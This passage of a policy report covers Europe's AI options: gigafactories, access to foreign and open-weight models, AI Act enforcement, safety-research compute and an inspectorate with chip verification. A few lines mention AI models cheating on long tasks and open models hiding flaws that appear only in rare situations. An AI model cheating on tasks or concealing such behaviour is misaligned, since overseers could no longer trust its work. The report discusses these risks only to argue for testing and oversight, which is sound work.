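A gigafactory with many small customers would have to compete with private cloud companies that rent out the same chips. Hess and Sieker suggest that it offer help with getting started, ready-made software and continuing support. They also want bidders to show demand forecasts and commitments from named users.

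That demand would have to be enormous. Hess and Sieker define a low-to-moderate workload as one that runs on one to a few dozen chips for hours or a few days. If a typical job took 20 chips for three days, a site with 100,000 chips could run 5,000 such jobs at once and about 600,000 a year. Seven gigafactories at their minimum full size could run more than 3.6 million a year. Europe's start-ups and universities won't fine-tune that many models, so most of the work would have to be inference.

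Whether there is enough inference demand to fill seven gigafactories depends mostly on how quickly European organisations start using AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and whether they run them on European machines. A model with 40 billion active parameters needs roughly 8 × 10^10 FLOP to produce one token. Chips are less efficient at inference than at training, so this estimate assumes that an H100 achieves 10% of its peak, or about 1,250 tokens a second. It also assumes that the site runs at half load on average. A large gigafactory would then produce about 5 × 10^12 tokens a day, or 12,000 for every person in the EU. Chatbot use would leave most of that unused. Agents use far more, and at 10 million tokens a day each, about half a million of them would occupy the whole site.

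### Do gigafactories suit inference?

A computing site can serve users far away, because a signal takes only about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, while a long answer from a model takes several seconds. A site in Finland could therefore serve a hospital in Spain. Robots and self-driving cars, however, have to react within milliseconds and keep working when the connection fails, so they need small models on their own hardware. Some of the uses von der Leyen singles out, such as autonomous driving and AI in factories, would therefore need a gigafactory mainly for training and adapting models.

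Inference also doesn't need such large sites, because operators can spread it over several smaller ones. A gigafactory built mainly to run models would hardly use the fast network between its racks. In the budget of the proposed CERN for AI, that network costs 15% as much as the chips, which is wasteful but not ruinous. But operators can build a large site where electricity is cheap and share its spare capacity among many users.

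Scheduling would have to change more, because public supercomputers run jobs from a queue. The operator would have to keep part of the machine always available for urgent requests. At night, when fewer come in, it could lend those chips to jobs that can wait, such as fine-tuning or analyzing a large archive. That works well with small jobs that engineers can pause, but not with a frontier training run.

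Gigafactories can do this work, but a larger number of ordinary data centres could do most of it too. The strongest reason to build at this scale is still training, and Hess and Sieker found too few customers for that.

### Guaranteed access to foreign models

The third argument for adoption assumes that Europe can rely on models it doesn't own. The best-developed version is in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote in a personal capacity. The paper argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to remake economies and societies, Europe will need guaranteed access to the best models, either from abroad or by building its own. It covers both options but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

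The budget of the proposed CERN for AI supports that ranking, since €31.5 billion would buy only about one generation of competitive hardware. With foreign models, Europe pays for what it uses and the labs' investors bear the cost of failed experiments. But this argument is about access rather than adoption, which the strategy explicitly leaves out. A government might want guaranteed access mainly for its cyber defence agency and do little to get AI into hospitals.

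A contract with a lab can limit price rises. It can also address withdrawn versions, since a hospital that has tested its software on one model must repeat the tests on the next. The lab could promise several years' notice or keep the old version running for a fee. But no contract with Anthropic would have helped in June 2026, when the American government ordered access suspended. To guarantee access, Europe also needs a promise from Washington not to suspend it, and some way to penalize a breach.

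Europe has several things to bargain with:

| What Europe could offer | Why Americans would want it | How firm Europe's hold is |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and electricity for data centres | Labs are short of both | The buildings stay in Europe, but the owner can move the work elsewhere |
| ASML's chipmaking machines | Makers of the most advanced chips can't do without them | Strong, but withholding them would hurt ASML and invite retaliation |
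| Paying customers | Labs need revenue to fund training | Weak unless customers have another model to turn to |
| Industrial data | Labs can't find it on the internet | Lost once Europe has handed the data over |

The extra data centres that *Europe 2031* recommends would give European governments some control over the machines that serve their citizens, even if the chips and models were American. But an American company operating in Frankfurt still has to obey a US export order, and it could switch off a model there as quickly as Anthropic did in June.

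Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European digital infrastructure, regards the bargain as a trap, and it could become one. Before the deal, Europe can refuse to provide sites or customers. Ten years later, its companies and ministries will have built their work around American models, and leaving will be slow and expensive. The American side can then ask for more, perhaps in a dispute about trade or the regulation of technology companies. To avoid this, Europe would have to keep some bargaining power, for example by approving data centres in stages or by requiring public bodies to be able to switch models.

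The Belgian entrepreneur Jo Caudron wants Europe to leave the AI race. If that means no longer trying to match the leaders' biggest models, it fits well with negotiating guaranteed access to those models. But giving up model development altogether would weaken Europe's negotiating position, because a buyer with no alternative has to accept the seller's terms. Mistral is useful to Europe in these negotiations even if most Europeans never use its models.

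### Open-weight models as a fallback

In her September *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) also proposed a European corporation to buy and stockpile critical raw materials, because the EU depends on China for more than 80% of many of them. Downloaded open-weight AI models are similar to a stockpile, because anyone who has them can keep running them whatever their developer or a foreign government decides.

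The Silicon Continent essay builds on this. When a reader asked why Europe should join an unprofitable fight, Silicon Continent replied that it didn't want Europe to, and that Europe should stay several tiers behind the frontier as one way of keeping its options open while so much is uncertain. Open models also limit what the labs can charge, because no one will pay much more for a closed model if a free one is good enough.

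The quality of the fallback depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

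In a comment on Silicon Continent, however, a co-author of the CERN for AI proposal suspects Chinese developers of inflating their test results. The co-author cites an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May by the US government's AI testing centre, as a sign that the gap is growing. The US government has a stake in the answer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than the model tested. Still, developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so the true gap is probably somewhat more than three months. Even a one-year gap would hardly matter for translation or customer service, but it would matter a lot to a cyber defence agency whose attackers had the newest model.

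Relying on Chinese models also has risks. Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones, and although Europeans could keep using the models they had already downloaded, those would be out of date within a year or two. Europeans also can't tell from a model's weights what data the developer used, or whether the model has flaws that appear only in rare situations. Engineers can test for such flaws and retrain the model to some extent, but they can't be sure of finding everything. American open models would reduce the dependence on China, and so would Mistral's newest model if the company publishes the weights.

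A stored model is useless without chips to run it on. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. A large hospital could afford that, but a village doctor couldn't. If Washington cut off American models, millions of Europeans would need to share whatever chips were available, and their software would have to work with the replacement model from the first day.

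This may be the best reason for supporters of adoption to want public compute. By the estimate above, one large gigafactory could supply everyone in the EU with 12,000 tokens a day from a medium-sized open model, enough to keep essential services going. Hospitals and ministries would have to test the replacement model in advance. They would also need a contractual right to priority over commercial customers, who would all want the same chips at once.

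## What each course would do for Europe's weight in AI safety and governance

Europe's influence over AI safety could come from its market, its technical experts, its control of supplies that others need, or its place in international negotiations. If any of these requires a European frontier model, Europe has a reason to build one even if the model never pays for itself.

### Rules for foreign developers

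The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developers of these models, most of them American, must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents.

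Compute is a crude measure of a model's danger, but regulators can know it early. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also make a developer reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

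The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, left the duties for models largely unchanged. They mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, by more than a year. Brussels thus kept its power over the labs while easing the demands on organisations that use their models. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook".

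These powers depend on foreign labs wanting European customers, as so far most do, and not on Europe having a lab of its own. According to *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options from the Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

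A company can also keep its models out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld the versions of Llama that can read images from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Putting adoption first would make the European market bigger, so withholding a model would cost a company more. But it would also make it harder for Brussels to be strict, because an official would hesitate to order the withdrawal of a model that half of Europe's hospitals were using, unless the hospitals had a tested replacement.

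CFG argues that Europe's power to export its rules depends on its economic size. That is a good reason to want growth, but adopting AI could produce growth as well as a lab could.

Having a domestic lab can also weaken Europe's rules. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed putting binding duties on general-purpose models in the AI Act, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 Mistral joined more than 40 other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in important parts of the Act. If Europe spent €30 billion on a frontier model, its governments would have a much stronger incentive to regulate the developer lightly.

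### Does expertise require a lab?

An office gains little from the right to inspect a model if it can't interpret what it finds. Nicole Lemke of interface told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise compounds across capabilities, talent and the ability to evaluate AI systems. This is probably the best governance argument for a European lab, because people who have trained large models know where to look for problems.

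Britain's experience suggests that a government can get much of this expertise without owning a lab. The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks. It cannot compel developers to cooperate, but in 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. In April 2026 it published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. The Commission was still seeking access to that model in May.

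Part of the explanation is timing, since the Commission's enforcement powers were still three months away. The AI Act also focuses on models on the EU market, so the AI Office has much less power over a model that the developer hasn't yet released there. Both institutions need the developer's cooperation to get early access, and the British have more to offer. They recruited researchers from leading labs, and their tests help a developer find faults before its customers do. They also can't fine anybody, so a developer may well be more willing to show an unfinished model to them than to its regulator.

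Britain has Google DeepMind in London, which supplies talent even though its owner is American. Having a lab nearby probably helps, but the British government didn't have to build one.

The measures CFG considers most urgent include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Hiring 100 specialists at €500,000 each, the annual staff cost assumed in the plan for a CERN for AI, would cost €50 million a year, or about half a percent of that plan's annual budget. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacks independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. In her September speech, von der Leyen offered to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation and verification. For the next year or two, borrowing British expertise is likely to help more than a laboratory that has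 yet to open.

Some questions, such as how a harmful behavior develops during training, are hard to answer without training models. But researchers can study many of them by training small models or altering large open-weight ones. This work takes public compute, though much less than a frontier training run.

### Public compute for safety research

In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) made an early proposal to use EuroHPC this way. They argued that its machines were too small and too widely shared to produce frontier models. EuroHPC's access route for AI offered at most 20% of the time on suitable machines. Demand for large allocations was also low. Of the 120 AI applications EuroHPC had received by September 2023, 90 were for small test or development allocations.

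The machines were still among the most powerful that any government made available to researchers. Bas and Acelas therefore wanted to open them to work that the big labs neglect. Under their proposal, EuroHPC would lower the minimum size of AI projects so that smaller research groups could take part. The AI Office would get a compute fund to spend at its own discretion on research and on tools for evaluating frontier models. The AI Factories could then serve as a trial for a later CERN for AI.

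There is no sign that the Commission created the fund, though in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help, including specialists and testing tools, to assess risks from general-purpose models. Safety researchers can apply for time at the AI Factories like anyone else. The gigafactory call reserves none of the first publicly bought computing time for safety.

Such a reserve could be small. A share the size of the EUROPA consortium's, about 2,500 H100s, could keep roughly 150 copies of a trillion-parameter open-weight model running continuously. Researchers could give these copies long tasks and record how often they cheat, or retrain them to see which safeguards survive.

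Chips matter less for testing closed models, because the developer runs the model on its own machines and the tester connects from outside. A compute fund would therefore improve the AI Office's methods but would not give it access to unreleased American models.

### A laboratory or an inspectorate?

People disagree about whether Europe should go further and build a public frontier laboratory for the sake of safety. Chatham House, a London think tank, sets out the case for an international institute devoted to safety research. Because it would have no shareholders, the institute could produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as common tests of reliability and tools for auditors. It could also attract researchers who don't want to work for a technology giant. CFG wants an institution that also has enough compute to train frontier models, in partnership with countries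 such as Canada and Japan.

An institute that only studies safety would probably not control the most capable models. Chatham House warns that it would depend on companies to share them and might always be behind. If it trained its own frontier models, it could study them but would also become another competitor.

The AI Act offers Europe a partial alternative to building its own frontier models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so it could appoint researchers from a public institute, who would then have legal access to American models.

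Critics of the CERN idea think more research is the wrong priority because enforcement and political will are missing. They argue that a new European lab would be two or three generations behind the leading labs and would not change how those labs behave. Merging all the leading labs during a pause in development would help, they say, but they see no chance of it. They want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for international oversight of some kind.

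The worry about adding a competitor seems exaggerated if the lab is that far behind, because the leaders would have little reason to speed up. It becomes more serious if the lab succeeds. The sovereignty case for a European model is strongest if anyone can download it, but if the model turned out to be dangerous, ordering its withdrawal would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. CFG recommends research into making open models harder to misuse, and Europe would need good results from that research before it published a frontier model.

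Red lines also need research into verification, because a ban that nobody can check relies on trust. Belfield describes one possible check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

The gigafactories would be a good place to try this. Public buyers could write the tests into their contracts, and the sites would have tens of thousands of chips and real customers with secrets to protect. CFG hopes that Europe, as a neutral broker, can offer such technology to rival powers.

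The inspectorate does not have to wait for a treaty either. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its early work was modest, and an AI agency could also start small, by agreeing on test methods.

### Chips and a seat at the table

Belfield explores four institutions that could build on one another. The last column of the table lists what Europe could contribute to each without a frontier model.

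| Institution | How it would work | Europe's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Developers report large training runs in advance; later, regulators audit data centres and approve releases | The AI Act and the AI Office |
| International AI Agency | It brings national rules into line and monitors them, as an IAEA for AI | Inspectors and methods of verification |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Only countries whose rules the agency has certified may import advanced chips | ASML's chipmaking machines |
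| US-led allied project | The United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together | Money, sites and researchers |

Access to advanced chips is the incentive throughout. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML is one of those AI supply-chain companies, so Europe would matter to a chip agreement whether or not it had a frontier model. But the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, and the US government also has a say because the machines contain American parts. Data-centre inspections would give Europe less influence because, according to CFG, it hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute.

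A European lab would help most in the allied project, because Europe could bring an experienced team as well as money. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. He also thinks a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. A large gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would take about 160 years to complete that run, so on this forecast Europe would need partners.

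But Belfield wrote in September 2024, when an American executive order still required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. After the June 2026 suspension, Europeans would also want guaranteed access before funding an American-led project. At CERN itself, Chatham House explains, each member state has one vote and a simple majority decides. The United States would be unlikely to accept those terms for its most valuable technology.

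Europe could put an AI agreement on the agenda without a frontier model, but it would have less control over the details. Ireland did this for nuclear weapons, which it didn't have, when it began the campaign at the United Nations that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union then worked out most of the text between them.

### The American accord and the Dublin summit

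In September 2026, big American technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding code of conduct (The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026). The code now has deadlines, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

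Meta is on that list even though it declined to sign the European code, which is awkward for Brussels. The White House could bring the companies together quickly because they are American and depend on its goodwill. A European lab would have given Brussels one more company to work with, but it wouldn't have changed how the other six behaved.

The EU's is still the only one of these arrangements backed by fines. But the companies will probably send Brussels the same audits they prepare for Washington, so the AI Office will need people who can judge their quality.

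EU leaders discussed these issues at their first AI summit, in Dublin on 13 November. Competitiveness came first on the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). Mistral's Arthur Mensch spoke to them about industry, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, spoke about safety. Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if it can't control AI (Burne, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*).

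For industry, von der Leyen named €500 billion, about sixteen times the budget of the proposed CERN for AI. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that it would pay for needs such as computing power and Europe's own frontier models. That would be a marked change from her September speech, in which she put adoption first. But Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes the money more broadly as investment in technological sovereignty. Von der Leyen expects it to come from private investors and the next EU budget, and promised a financing proposal.

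The summit produced little on safety beyond a date for further talks. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the EU would return to AI governance in February 2027. The American minimum standards should already be in place by then.
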